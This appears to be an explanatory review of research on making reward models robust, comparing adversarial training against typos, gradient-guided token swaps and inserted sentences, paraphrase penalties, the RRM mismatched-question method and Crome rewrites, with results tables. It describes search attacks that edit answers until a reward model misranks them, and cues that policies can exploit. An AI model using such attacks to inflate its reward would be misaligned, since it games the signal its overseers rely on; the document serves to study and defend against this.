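Tamber and colleagues trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and the Skywork collection. Their main reward model started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They applied the same methods to retrievers, which find documents for a query, and rerankers, which put the retrieved documents in order. All three kinds of model turn text into a score, so the same attacks work on each.

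They altered the answers in three ways:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with others that should raise the score, using a method known as HotFlip.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

HotFlip uses the fact that a language model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers. Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the reward with respect to it, which shows how the score responds to small changes in those numbers. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is e′ changes the score by about

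(e′ − e) · g.

A single backward pass gives the gradient g for every token, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every swap without scoring each altered text. The estimate is rough because it treats the score as changing linearly between the two tokens, so the attacker then runs the most promising candidates through the reward model to get their true scores.

During training, each answer gets one round of alteration, and the loss gains a squared hinge penalty:

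w × max(0, r(x, A′) − r(x, A))².

The weight w sets the strength of the hinge penalty, which applies only when the altered answer scores higher than the original. If the original scores 0.8 and the altered version 0.4, the hinge penalty is zero, whereas Wu and colleagues' penalty is 1.6. If the scores are reversed, the hinge penalty is 0.16w.

This one-sided rule suits typos and stray sentences, which can make an answer worse but shouldn't make it better. But it doesn't stop a typo from lowering a good answer's score so much that a worse answer beats it. Paraphrases should leave quality unchanged, so Tamber and colleagues penalise the squared difference in scores in both directions, as Wu and colleagues did. Tamber's team used Gemma-3-27B to generate the paraphrases.

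### Worst-case noise on token embeddings

Instead of changing the text, a developer can add noise directly to the embeddings. Random noise would mostly be harmless, so Tamber and colleagues look for noise that does as much damage as possible. They use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method from image recognition. It starts from a random shift δ of length at most ε, moves it in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shortens it again if it has grown longer than ε. Tamber and colleagues take only one such step, and apply the noise to the prompt as well as the answers. Training then minimises

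L(e) + L(e + δ),

the Bradley–Terry loss on the clean embeddings plus the loss on the shifted ones.

For small ε, this penalises scores that change steeply with the embeddings. Suppose the chosen answer leads the rejected one by g points, and G is the length of the gradient of that lead with respect to the embeddings. The worst shift then reduces the lead by about εG, so the second term is roughly −ln σ(g − εG). With a lead of 2 and εG equal to 1, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. Training can lower it by widening the lead or by making the scores less sensitive to changes in the embeddings.

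Embedding noise is appealing because it isn't tied to any one kind of edit. But the shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any real token, and the distance from the original token to the nearest other token can be far greater than ε. A reward model can therefore have smooth scores close to each training example and still make large errors when a few words change.

Tamber and colleagues also trained a model on a combination of simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, sentence insertion and embedding noise. To save computation, they applied the noise and one randomly chosen type of text alteration to each answer. They left out paraphrases because these had helped so little on their own. Training the 3-billion-parameter reward model this way took about nine hours on four H100 GPUs.

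They trained each method at three strengths. For medium, they chose the strength with the lowest loss on ordinary held-out pairs, excluding the added penalties. The weak and strong settings had to have a higher loss than medium but a lower loss than a reward model without the extra training. This rule favours settings that improve ordinary performance, which matters for the later comparison with Wu and colleagues.

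### How hard the attacks search

Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on prompts from RewardBench 2 that come with one chosen and three rejected answers. They removed every prompt on which any of the compared models already scored a rejected answer above the chosen one, then sampled 100 of the rest. The attacks edited each rejected answer to make it score higher than the chosen one. The attack success rate is the share of the 300 rejected answers for which this worked.

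Every model therefore starts from a correct ranking, but the results exclude pairs that any model initially misranked. When two scores are closer, a smaller change is enough to reverse the ranking.

The search keeps 16 versions of an answer at a time. At each step, it makes 16 variants of each version, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16, some of which may come from the previous step. It continues for up to 512 steps, so one attack can score as many as 131,072 texts. The gradient-guided attack against one reward model took about 24 hours on a single H100.

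The tests include simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, and a third kind of attack that none of the models trained on. In this attack, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, proposes replacements that fit the surrounding text, so the edited answers remain much more readable than those from the other two attacks. Like simple edits, these swaps don't require access to the reward model's internals.

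Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to the chosen answer without any search. The attack counts as a success if the score rises at all. The test sentences differ from the training sentences.

### Which training protects against which attack

The table shows attack success rates for the medium-strength reward models, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps. Sentence insertion has no steps.

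| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
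| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training protects best against the kind of edit it uses. Training on gradient-guided swaps also helps a good deal against simple edits, more than training on simple edits helps against gradient-guided swaps. Embedding noise gives modest protection against all the attacks. Surprisingly, training reward models on inserted sentences protects them better than embedding noise does against all three kinds of edit, but in rerankers it made all three attack searches slightly more successful.

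Sentence insertion directly addresses a problem that was small in reward models. Adding an unrelated sentence raised the untreated reward model's score in only 2.33% of cases, compared with 31.2% for the retriever, so reward models evidently already penalize most irrelevant sentences.

The combined model does best overall at medium strength, but a single method at higher strength can do better. After strong training on gradient-guided swaps alone, simple edits succeeded 30.3% of the time, gradient-guided swaps 42.0% and masked-language-model swaps 89.7%, all lower than for the combined model in the table. The model's loss on ordinary pairs was still lower than the untreated model's, and its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 62.8%, against 62.9% for the combined model. Part of the advantage attributed to variety may therefore depend on which training strengths were compared.

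None of these methods had much effect on ordinary accuracy. The untreated reward model averaged 63.3% on the two benchmarks, and the medium-strength models ranged from 62.7% to 63.4%. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 66.9% to 67.8% with combined training. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses of up to 5.7 points.

Masked-language-model swaps still worked against the combined model 97.0% of the time. Some of these successes may not be reward model errors, because the swaps are allowed to change the answer's meaning. In one example, the rejected answer was a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps in the second half of the text, it scored higher than a refusal. It was still the worse answer, because the first five steps of the guide were intact. But the end had turned into garbled warnings about outrage, harm and illegality, which a reward model has some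 reason to score higher than the original ending.

Tamber and colleagues say that in a test with only one edit, many of the score increases may come from a sensible change of word. They don't report how often people would still prefer the chosen answer after a full attack, so the 97.0% is an upper limit on how often the reward model was wrong.

### Why steps to success matter

An attack's success rate depends on how long the attacker searches, so a short search can make a partial defence look almost complete. Tamber and colleagues tested simple edits against their retriever with two search budgets. With 8 versions at a time, 8 variants of each and 128 steps, training on simple edits cut the attack success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With the full budget of 16 versions, 16 variants and 512 steps, the rate was 99.7% without that training and 78.0% with it.

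The average number of steps can show progress that isn't visible in the success rate. Combined training lowered the success of masked-language-model swaps by only 2.3 points, but it raised the average from 49 steps to 83. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, so the average rises both when more attacks fail and when successful ones take longer. Excluding failures, attacks with these swaps took about 45 steps before combined training and about 70 after it. For simple edits, combined training made more attacks fail and also roughly doubled the average length of successful ones, from about 68 steps to about 135.

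Work on other language models supports reporting how much effort an attack takes alongside how often it succeeds. Howe et al., in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that more attack compute steadily raised success rates, even against adversarially trained models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that one jailbreak may take ten times as many attempts as another, yet both count equally as successes.

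The number of steps an attack takes is only a loose guide to how dangerous it is in policy training. A KL penalty would be large for hundreds of misspellings but much smaller for word swaps that fit their context. Word swaps are therefore the attack whose results most resemble text that a policy might write, and they are also the attack that combined training does least to prevent.

### Why the two studies disagree about paraphrases

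The two studies found similarly modest effects but drew different conclusions. In Wu and colleagues' study, the penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it in the fourth. In Tamber and colleagues' study, paraphrase training lowered attack success rates by only 0.6 to 1.3 points, but attacks took 26% to 31% more steps on average. Wu and colleagues emphasise how well paraphrase training generalises, while Tamber and colleagues dropped it from their combined method.

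One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues tested fixed changes, while Tamber and colleagues used a search, which tries many edits and keeps those that work. Suppose that paraphrase training halves the share of random edits that reverse a ranking, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. If an attacker tries 256 independent edits, the chance of finding one that works falls only from 92% to 72%. With 2,560 edits, it is above 99.99% both before and after training. Training can therefore remove half of the weak points and still offer almost no protection against a long search.

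Tamber and colleagues also ran a test that replaced the long search with a single edit to each rejected answer. Paraphrase training generally helped little there too, which suggests that the long search isn't the whole explanation. But this test counts any increase in score as a failure. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1 point and an edit raises the rejected answer's score by 1.2. If training reduces that increase to 0.6, the edit no longer changes the ranking, so Wu and colleagues would record an improvement, while the one-edit test would record a failure both before and after training. The one-edit test could therefore miss the benefit of a penalty on squared differences, which mainly reduces the size of score changes.

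The studies also differ in which answers they alter. Wu and colleagues mostly alter both, so effects common to both cancel out. Tamber and colleagues set a harder test by editing only the rejected answer, so any increase in its score favours the attacker.

The largest difference is in the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10, while Tamber and colleagues used weights between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁹, or about 0.0005 to 0.002. These weights aren't directly comparable because the losses and score scales differ, but we can compare each penalty with the main loss it is added to. For Wu and colleagues, a 1-point difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase adds 10 to the loss, while a 1-point error in predicting the rating adds 1. For Tamber and colleagues, at the medium weight, a 1-point difference adds about 0.001 and a 10-point difference about 0.1, while scoring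 the chosen and rejected answers equally adds 0.69.

Their rule for choosing strengths helps explain the small weights. It selects the setting with the lowest loss on ordinary pairs, and even the strong setting must improve on the untreated model. Wu and colleagues instead accepted lower accuracy on ordinary inputs in exchange for robustness. On the transformation that quotes the better answer, a weight of 1 gave them only a fifth of the gain they got with a weight of 20.

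Tamber and colleagues tested whether more paraphrase training gives more robustness, and found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.14 for the three search attacks. But their strongest paraphrase weight was just four times the weakest, compared with 4,096 times for simple edits and 1,024 times for gradient-guided swaps. Among the paraphrase settings, the weakest did best against simple edits, which succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the strongest. Over such a narrow range of weights, chance differences between training runs could easily hide a trend. The result shows that light paraphrase training does little, but it doesn't show what a penalty as strong as Wu and colleagues' would do.

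The main losses may matter as well. Ratings fix the scale of the scores in Wu and colleagues' model. The Bradley–Terry loss has no target score, so a reward model can spread its scores widely as long as the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. It can then reduce a paraphrase penalty partly by shrinking all its scores. Halving them, for example, cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing which edits reverse a ranking. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* gives some evidence that scale matters, reporting that Bradley–Terry training leaves reward models prone to over-optimisation and that limiting unusually large scores makes them more robust on unseen inputs. Neither paraphrase study compares the two losses directly.

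Different base models are a weaker explanation for why the studies disagree. Each study compares its hardened reward models with an untreated one built from the same base, so a fragile base alone can't produce the disagreement. Paraphrase training also did little for Tamber and colleagues' retriever, which starts from a BERT model, or their reranker, which starts from Qwen3-0.6B. The reranker became slightly easier to attack with simple edits. These attacks took 114 steps on average, down from 122 without the training.

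The base model and training data can still affect how much room a reward model has to improve. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, to the researchers' knowledge, had no adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded against 86.0% of rejected answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% for the 3-billion one and 84.0% for the 8-billion one. The 3-billion-parameter model is built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as is Tamber and colleagues' own reward model, yet it resisted simple edits better than their combined model did. More preference data may have helped, but the results for the other two sizes show that it doesn't reliably do so.

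Penalty strength is the best-supported explanation, because the difference is so large and Wu and colleagues' own results depend on it. Search probably adds to the gap. Researchers could test this directly by training one base model on one set of preference pairs, varying the paraphrase weight over several orders of magnitude, and running both reWordBench and the search attacks on every version. They could also add paraphrases to the combined method. *MixAT* (2025) combines text changes with embedding noise when training language models to resist jailbreaks, and reports better protection across attacks than earlier methods that used only one. Tamber and colleagues judged paraphrases only by their results when used alone, so they may have discarded a method that works better alongside embedding noise.

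## Pairing answers with the wrong question

Paraphrases and typos change the answer but not the question. A developer can also keep the answers as they are and pair them with a different question. Their length, formatting and tone stay the same, but they no longer answer what the user asked.

Reward model scores often depend little on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and Wang, 2025) found that removing the problem statement barely changed reward scores, while altering the numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two longer versions of good answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question. On helpfulness prompts, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version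 higher only 50% of the time.

Liu and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's robust reward model (RRM) method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It takes the mismatched answers from elsewhere in the preference dataset, so developers need neither a list of the cues they want to remove nor a language model to write new text.

### Why ordinary pairs can't always separate a cue from quality

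Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph. The question and the two answers determine a contextual signal, S, which is how much better one answer suits the question than the other. The two answers alone determine an artifact, A, which covers cues such as length, bold text or a stock phrase. The preference label depends on S and may also depend directly on A. If it doesn't depend directly on A, the cues only seem to matter because better answers tend to have them.

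Ordinary preference pairs can't always distinguish these two cases. The proof uses the extreme case in which A and S are perfectly correlated. Suppose that the better answer is always the longer one, and that the gap in length always equals the gap in quality. Then three scoring rules,

2S, S + A and 2A,

give the same score gap on every training pair and so have the same loss. They differ only on new answers, such as a bad answer with a lot of padding. When the correlation is imperfect, the pairs that break it carry some information about which rule is right, but there may be few of them.

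This also limits methods that try to remove cues without adding data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's internal representation into a part that determines the reward and a part meant to hold cues. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from the cue part, and the network is trained to remove the information that makes this possible. But if length predicts the labels, this removes length from the cue part, while the preference loss favours keeping it in the reward part. The main safeguard is a penalty on how much information the reward part carries. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and flattery, so the method may work in practice, but the labels alone don't identify which features are cues.

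### Fourteen new pairs for each original

RRM shuffles the dataset twice, which gives every example two random partners. Suppose a question about why the sky is blue gets a bread recipe and a sorting program as its partners. Each of the three examples has a chosen and a rejected answer, so there are six answers to place under the question about the sky. They form 15 pairs:

| Answers in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
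|---|---|---|
| Both about the sky | 1 | The original winner |
| One about the sky, one borrowed | 8 | The answer about the sky wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

The rule for the eight mixed pairs assumes that even the rejected answer about the sky is acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it in response to that question.

Across the whole dataset, every answer wins four mixed pairs under its own question and loses four under other questions. No feature of the answer alone, known or unknown, can therefore predict the winner of a mixed pair, and a reward model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on these pairs.

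Two of the six ties pair the chosen and rejected answers from a borrowed example. The reward model therefore trains on the same two answers twice, with a winner under the right question and as a tie under the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues began with 700,000 preference pairs, so this construction yields about 9.8 million more. Many are too easy to be useful. To find the harder ones, they first trained an ordinary pairwise preference model from Gemma-2-9b-it on the original pairs and ran it on a random half of the added ones. They kept a pair if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value. The correct value is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so they kept a mixed pair if the model gave the on-topic answer a probability of 80% or less, and a tie if it gave either answer 70% or more.

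About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million candidates, or 35%, remained. Adding the originals brought the training set to 2.4 million examples. Many of the remaining candidates are probably ties, since the first model had never trained on any.

The filter also changed the balance of answer lengths. The chosen answer was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final data the lengths are more even, and chosen answers are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones. Before filtering, the mixed pairs are built to have balanced lengths, so this reversal must come from the filter. Presumably the first model often scored a long borrowed answer higher than a short on-topic one, and the filter kept those mistakes for training.

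### How far the ties reduce the weight on length

Liu and colleagues claim that training on the original and added pairs removes the direct effect of the cue on the label. We can test this with a small model that extends the earlier length example, in which the longer answer won 80% of the original pairs and the fitted weight on length, w, was about 1.39. We add a second feature, relevance, with a weight so large that on-topic answers always beat borrowed ones, and assume that the two answers in every pair differ in length.

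Relevance then settles the eight mixed pairs, and they have almost no influence on w. Each tie contributes half a win for the longer answer and half a win for the shorter one. With one original pair and six ties, the loss that depends on w is

−3.8 ln σ(w) − 3.2 ln σ(−w),

and it is lowest at w = ln(3.8/3.2) ≈ 0.17. The ties remove most of the weight but not all of it. The filter weakens them further, because it leaves only about 2.4 added pairs per original. Even if all of those were ties, w would be about 0.35.

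The result is better if longer answers won because they were better. Suppose the model also has a quality feature that always matches length in the original pairs. Those pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1.39. In the ties, length differs but quality doesn't, since neither answer addresses the question, so the loss is lowest when length has a weight of zero and quality has a weight of 1.39. One tie per original pair is enough for the claim to hold exactly. But if raters just liked long answers, the original labels keep pushing the length weight up, and ties can only weaken that effect.

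The mixed pairs also matter more when relevance has a small weight. If being on topic adds only 1 point to the score, the eight mixed pairs bring w down to about 0.16 even without ties. This effect fades as training increases the weight on relevance, but it may still explain why leaving out the ties made little difference to the policies that Liu and colleagues trained.

### A reward model that fits the added labels and keeps the cue

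So far the model has added up separate contributions from relevance and length. A neural network can also combine them. Let t be 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for a borrowed one, and let ℓ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Consider the score

r = M × t + w × t × ℓ,

where M is large and w is 1.39. This reward model gives a bonus for length only when the answer is on topic. It fits all three kinds of pair:

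- In an original pair, both answers are on topic, so the longer one leads by 1.39, as in ordinary training.
- In a mixed pair, the on-topic answer leads by at least M.
- In a tie, both answers score exactly zero.

The added pairs therefore do nothing to reduce the length bonus. The combined rule has a lower loss than the additive one (4.66 versus 4.83 per original example) because it fits both the original preference for length and the ties. A language model can compute such a rule because it reads the question and answer together.

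Policies nearly always answer on topic, so in best-of-n sampling t would be 1 for every candidate, and the longer answer would get the same bonus as before the extra training.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes something close to this rule as the purpose of the ties. The paper's method, Crome, uses similar ties, and the paper explains that a model trained on them learns to reward bullet points only in answers that address the question. Given two equally good, relevant answers, a reward model that learned exactly this would still prefer the one with bullet points.

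The proof in the RRM paper is by contradiction. If the cue affected the label directly, the cue and the label would remain dependent once S is fixed, but the added pairs make them independent. However, every added pair contains at least one off-topic answer, so extending the conclusion to two on-topic answers requires assuming that a cue has the same effect whether or not the answers are relevant. It also requires assuming that the original labels contain no direct preference for the cue. Otherwise, some of the weight on the cue remains even in the additive model.

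The training data therefore remain ambiguous. The added pairs can distinguish a reward model that rewards quality from one that rewards length, but not from one that rewards length only in on-topic answers. The counterexample proves that this last rule is consistent with the training data, but experiments are needed to show whether a network learns it.

### The planted phrase

Liu and colleagues tested whether RRM would remove a cue they had planted. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. Next, they sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it, added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them, and selected the answer each reward model scored highest.

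A reward model that ignores the phrase should pick answers containing it about as often as they occur. One that always prefers the phrase will pick such an answer whenever the candidates include one. When 5% of answers contain the phrase, at least one candidate has it 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 96% of the time with 64, so the test with 64 candidates is much better at exposing a preference for the phrase.

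The RRM picked responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. The small additive model also predicts a large improvement. In the original pairs, the planted phrase appears only in winners, so its weight would grow without limit. With all six ties per example, the weight settles at about 0.30.

The candidates in this test were answers to the actual prompts, so the experiment is also relevant to the counterexample. A reward model that had learned to reward the phrase in every on-topic answer would have picked answers containing it as often as the ordinary reward model did. RRM picked them less often, so it evidently hadn't fully learned that rule. Policies selected with RRM also wrote shorter answers, which suggests that it also had a weaker preference for length.

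A phrase added at random is an easy cue to remove because it is unrelated to the answer's content. Length and formatting are harder to remove, since a longer answer may contain more useful detail and a list may make steps easier to follow. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues put some chosen answers in bold and added an emoji to some, then tested the emoji alone. RRM again picked answers with the cue less often, but these cues were also added at random.

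### Accuracy gains concentrate in hard chat

On RewardBench, RRM raised the average accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter comparer by 3.5 percentage points:

| Category | Original pairs only | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Hard chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Hard chat accounts for almost all of the gain in the average, because the changes in the other three categories nearly cancel out. Many of its pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which the rejected answer often responds to a slightly different instruction. RRM trains on a cruder version of this mismatch. The gain is therefore good evidence that the reward model is better at judging whether an answer fits the question, but weaker evidence that it has stopped rewarding superficial cues when all the answers are on topic.

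Two other teams have retrained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. Srivastava and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and Lu and colleagues used 70,000 pairs sampled from Liu and colleagues' dataset. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower RRM scored than each team's ordinary reward model.

| Study and reward model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
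|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 9B comparer | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2B comparer | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B comparer | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B scorer | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B scorer | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B scorer | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

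The hard-chat gain is the most reliable result. It appears in every row and in the four other settings that Srivastava and colleagues tested, which used smaller or different base models. Bukharin and colleagues, who developed a different defence, also say that comparing on-topic answers with borrowed ones is effective.

The loss on reasoning is less consistent across studies. Liu and colleagues suggest that cues matter less in mathematics and code, which would leave little for RRM to fix there. But reasoning scores improved in five of Srivastava and colleagues' six settings and in both of Lu and colleagues'. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model already scored 94.6% on reasoning before the extra training, while Lu and colleagues' scored 82.9% and had more room to improve.

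Safety results vary even more, and some of that is noise. Across three training runs, the safety accuracy of Srivastava and colleagues' ordinary 9-billion-parameter scorer had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, about as large as RRM's apparent gain. Lu and colleagues' losses are much larger, and how RRM constructs its training pairs may explain them. If a user asks for something harmful and the rejected answer complies, RRM labels that harmful answer as better than all four borrowed answers, even if one is a general refusal that would suit the request. It can also label a safe and an unsafe borrowed answer as a tie.

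Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest using a safety model to screen out pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe, or using AI feedback to check the labels against fixed rules. Lu and colleagues' method has a similar conflict. It rewards answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the question, so a refusal can score as less relevant than a harmful answer. They switch off this extra reward term in extreme cases.

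The way Lu and colleagues trained on ties may have worsened the declines in safety performance. A model that compares two answers can learn a tie as a probability of 50%, but a model that scores each answer separately needs a separate loss for ties. Srivastava and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry version, in which a 4-point gap between tied answers adds about 1.3 more to the loss than a gap of zero. Lu and colleagues used the squared difference, which adds 16 for the same gap if its weight is 1. That would push the reward model much harder to ignore differences between borrowed answers, including differences in safety.

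The training data for RRM contains no paraphrases or typos, so reWordBench tests whether RRM's benefits extend to them. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, which wasn't public, and tested their 9-billion-parameter models. RRM raised the comparer's accuracy on altered pairs from 60.0% to 64.7% and the scorer's from 61.5% to 65.7%. For the comparer, the gap between average accuracy on RewardBench and on reWordBench narrowed from 21.3 to 17.9 points. For the scorer, the gap stayed at about 18 points, because accuracy on the original pairs rose just as much.

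## Rewriting answers to change one property at a time

RRM's added pairs always include an off-topic answer, so they can't train a reward model to choose between two answers that both address the question. A language model can create pairs of on-topic answers by making an existing answer better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and leaving the rest unchanged. Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, combines these rewrites with ties like RRM's. It requires a list of qualities that make an answer good, but not a list of superficial cues. Other methods start from a known cue, such as flattery, and train the reward model to ignore it.

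### How Crome makes its training pairs

Srivastava's team starts from about 60,000 preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to write the new answers. Each original pair goes through six steps:

1. Gemini reads the question and both answers, and names five attributes that matter for this question.
2. For each attribute, it lists five features of an answer that would raise or lower it.
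3. It rewrites the chosen answer to be clearly worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer to be clearly better on one at a time. The prompts tell it to leave everything else unchanged.
4. A further prompt checks each rewrite, which fails if the attribute barely changed or if something else did.
5. Two answers to the same question, original or rewritten, go under an unrelated question with a tie label.
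6. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original pairs, judges the new ones. The same filter as in RRM keeps only those on which the baseline was wrong or unsure.

Each rewrite forms a pair with the answer it came from. The chosen answer ranks above its worsened version, and the improved version ranks above the original rejected answer. Each original pair yields ten rewritten pairs and about one tie. About 2.5 of these 11 remain after the checks and the filter, and adding them to the original pairs makes the final training set 3.5 times the size of the original dataset. If each prompt runs separately for each attribute, one original pair takes 26 calls to the language model, or about 1.6 million for the whole dataset.

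In one example, a user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes that matter. To make the chosen answer less accurate, it replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with a claim that they make the sky brighter. To worsen the format, it removes the table. Format is usually a superficial cue, but this user asked for a table, so a reward model should reward an answer for including one. Naming attributes separately for each question allows for such cases. But if Gemini names an attribute that doesn't matter for a question, the rewritten pairs will teach the reward model to favour it.

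### The preference loss and the tie loss

On the original and rewritten pairs, Crome uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. On ties, it averages the losses for the two possible winners:

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)].

This tie loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 1.13 when they differ by 2 points and 2.02 when they differ by 4. Its slope never exceeds one half, so a huge gap between tied answers pulls on the reward model hardly more than a gap of 4 does. The total to minimise is

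preference loss + λ × tie loss,

with λ set to 1. The paper prints a minus sign before λ. Taken literally, equal scores would then reduce the total by 0.69 and a gap of 2 would reduce it by 1.13, so training would push tied answers further and further apart. The paper's text describes the tie term as bringing the gap close to zero, which requires a plus sign.

### What the rewrites add to the ties

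The small additive model from the discussion of RRM shows how the two kinds of pair work together. If the better answer is always the longer one and wins 80% of the time, the original pairs determine only the sum of the quality weight q and the length weight w, which is 1.39.

Now add a rewritten pair that differs by the same amount in quality but not in length. Its label says that the better answer always wins, so its loss keeps falling as q grows. To keep the sum near 1.39, w has to fall, and nothing stops it at zero. With rewrites alone, the reward model would end up penalising length. Adding one tie per original pair gives the loss

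−0.8 ln σ(q + w) − 0.2 ln σ(−q − w) − ln σ(q) − ½ [ln σ(w) + ln σ(−w)],

which is lowest at about q = 2.38 and w = −0.34. The correct values are 1.39 and 0. A slight penalty on length remains because the rewritten pair claims certainty about a difference in quality on which raters agree only 80% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the rewrite changes only quality, not length. If the better version is also longer, the rewritten pair constrains only q + w, as the original pairs do. Only the ties then bring w to zero in the additive model, and they can't rule out a length bonus that applies only to on-topic answers. The rewritten pairs would reinforce that bonus, because both of their answers are on topic.

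### Quality edits that change superficial features

Srivastava and colleagues support Crome with a proof that makes the same assumption. They treat each attribute as either present or absent and assume that the true reward depends only on quality attributes and pairs of them. An ideal edit flips one quality attribute and leaves every superficial feature unchanged. With enough such edits, a standard method for fitting sparse models approximately recovers the true weights. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of superficial features. With five quality attributes, increasing the number of superficial features from 100 to 10,000 raises the relevant term in the bound by about 40%.

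The key assumption is that superficial features don't depend on quality attributes, so editing a quality attribute can't change them. In real edits, however, length may change with clarity, according to the paper, and some superficial features change when a rewrite changes a quality attribute. The paper gives this as a reason for including rewritten answers among the pairs labeled as ties.

In the global-warming example, the rewrites changed more than the property they targeted. The more accurate, more complete and clearer versions are all longer than the versions they beat, and only the more concise ones are shorter. The rewrite meant to improve only accuracy also dropped a reference to a nonexistent table, which Gemini had listed as a fault of clarity and format. The checking prompt still passed this rewrite. One example can't show how common such side effects are, and the paper doesn't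 report how much length or formatting changed across the dataset. The proof explains why changing one property at a time would help, but it doesn't establish that Crome's rewrites do so.

### Results against a standard reward model and RRM

The tests used three base models, each trained as a comparer and as a scorer. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower Crome's accuracy on RewardBench was.

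| Reward model | Average, against standard | Average, against RRM | Hard chat, against RRM | Safety, against RRM | Reasoning, against RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B comparer | +6.6 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +12.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B scorer | +6.3 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B comparer | +5.0 | +1.1 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B scorer | +8.1 | +2.6 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
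| Gemma-2-2B comparer | +16.9 | +4.5 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B scorer | +6.9 | +5.5 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

The clearest result is the gain in safety, which appears in all six settings. Safety was where RRM had been least reliable. RRM can label a harmful on-topic answer as better than a borrowed refusal, and Crome creates no such pairs. The largest gain over a standard model, 16.9 points, is weaker evidence for Crome than it seems, because the standard 2-billion-parameter comparer averaged only 53.8%, close to guessing.

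Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat in three of the six settings. One of these losses, 3.3 points, is an average over three training runs and is well outside the variation between them. The other two, both with Qwen, come from single runs. A likely reason for the losses is that Crome's training data has none of RRM's pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one, which are useful training for hard chat. In all six settings, Crome still beat the standard model by 7 to 17 points on hard chat, but it scored 0.3 to 1.5 points lower on ordinary chat.

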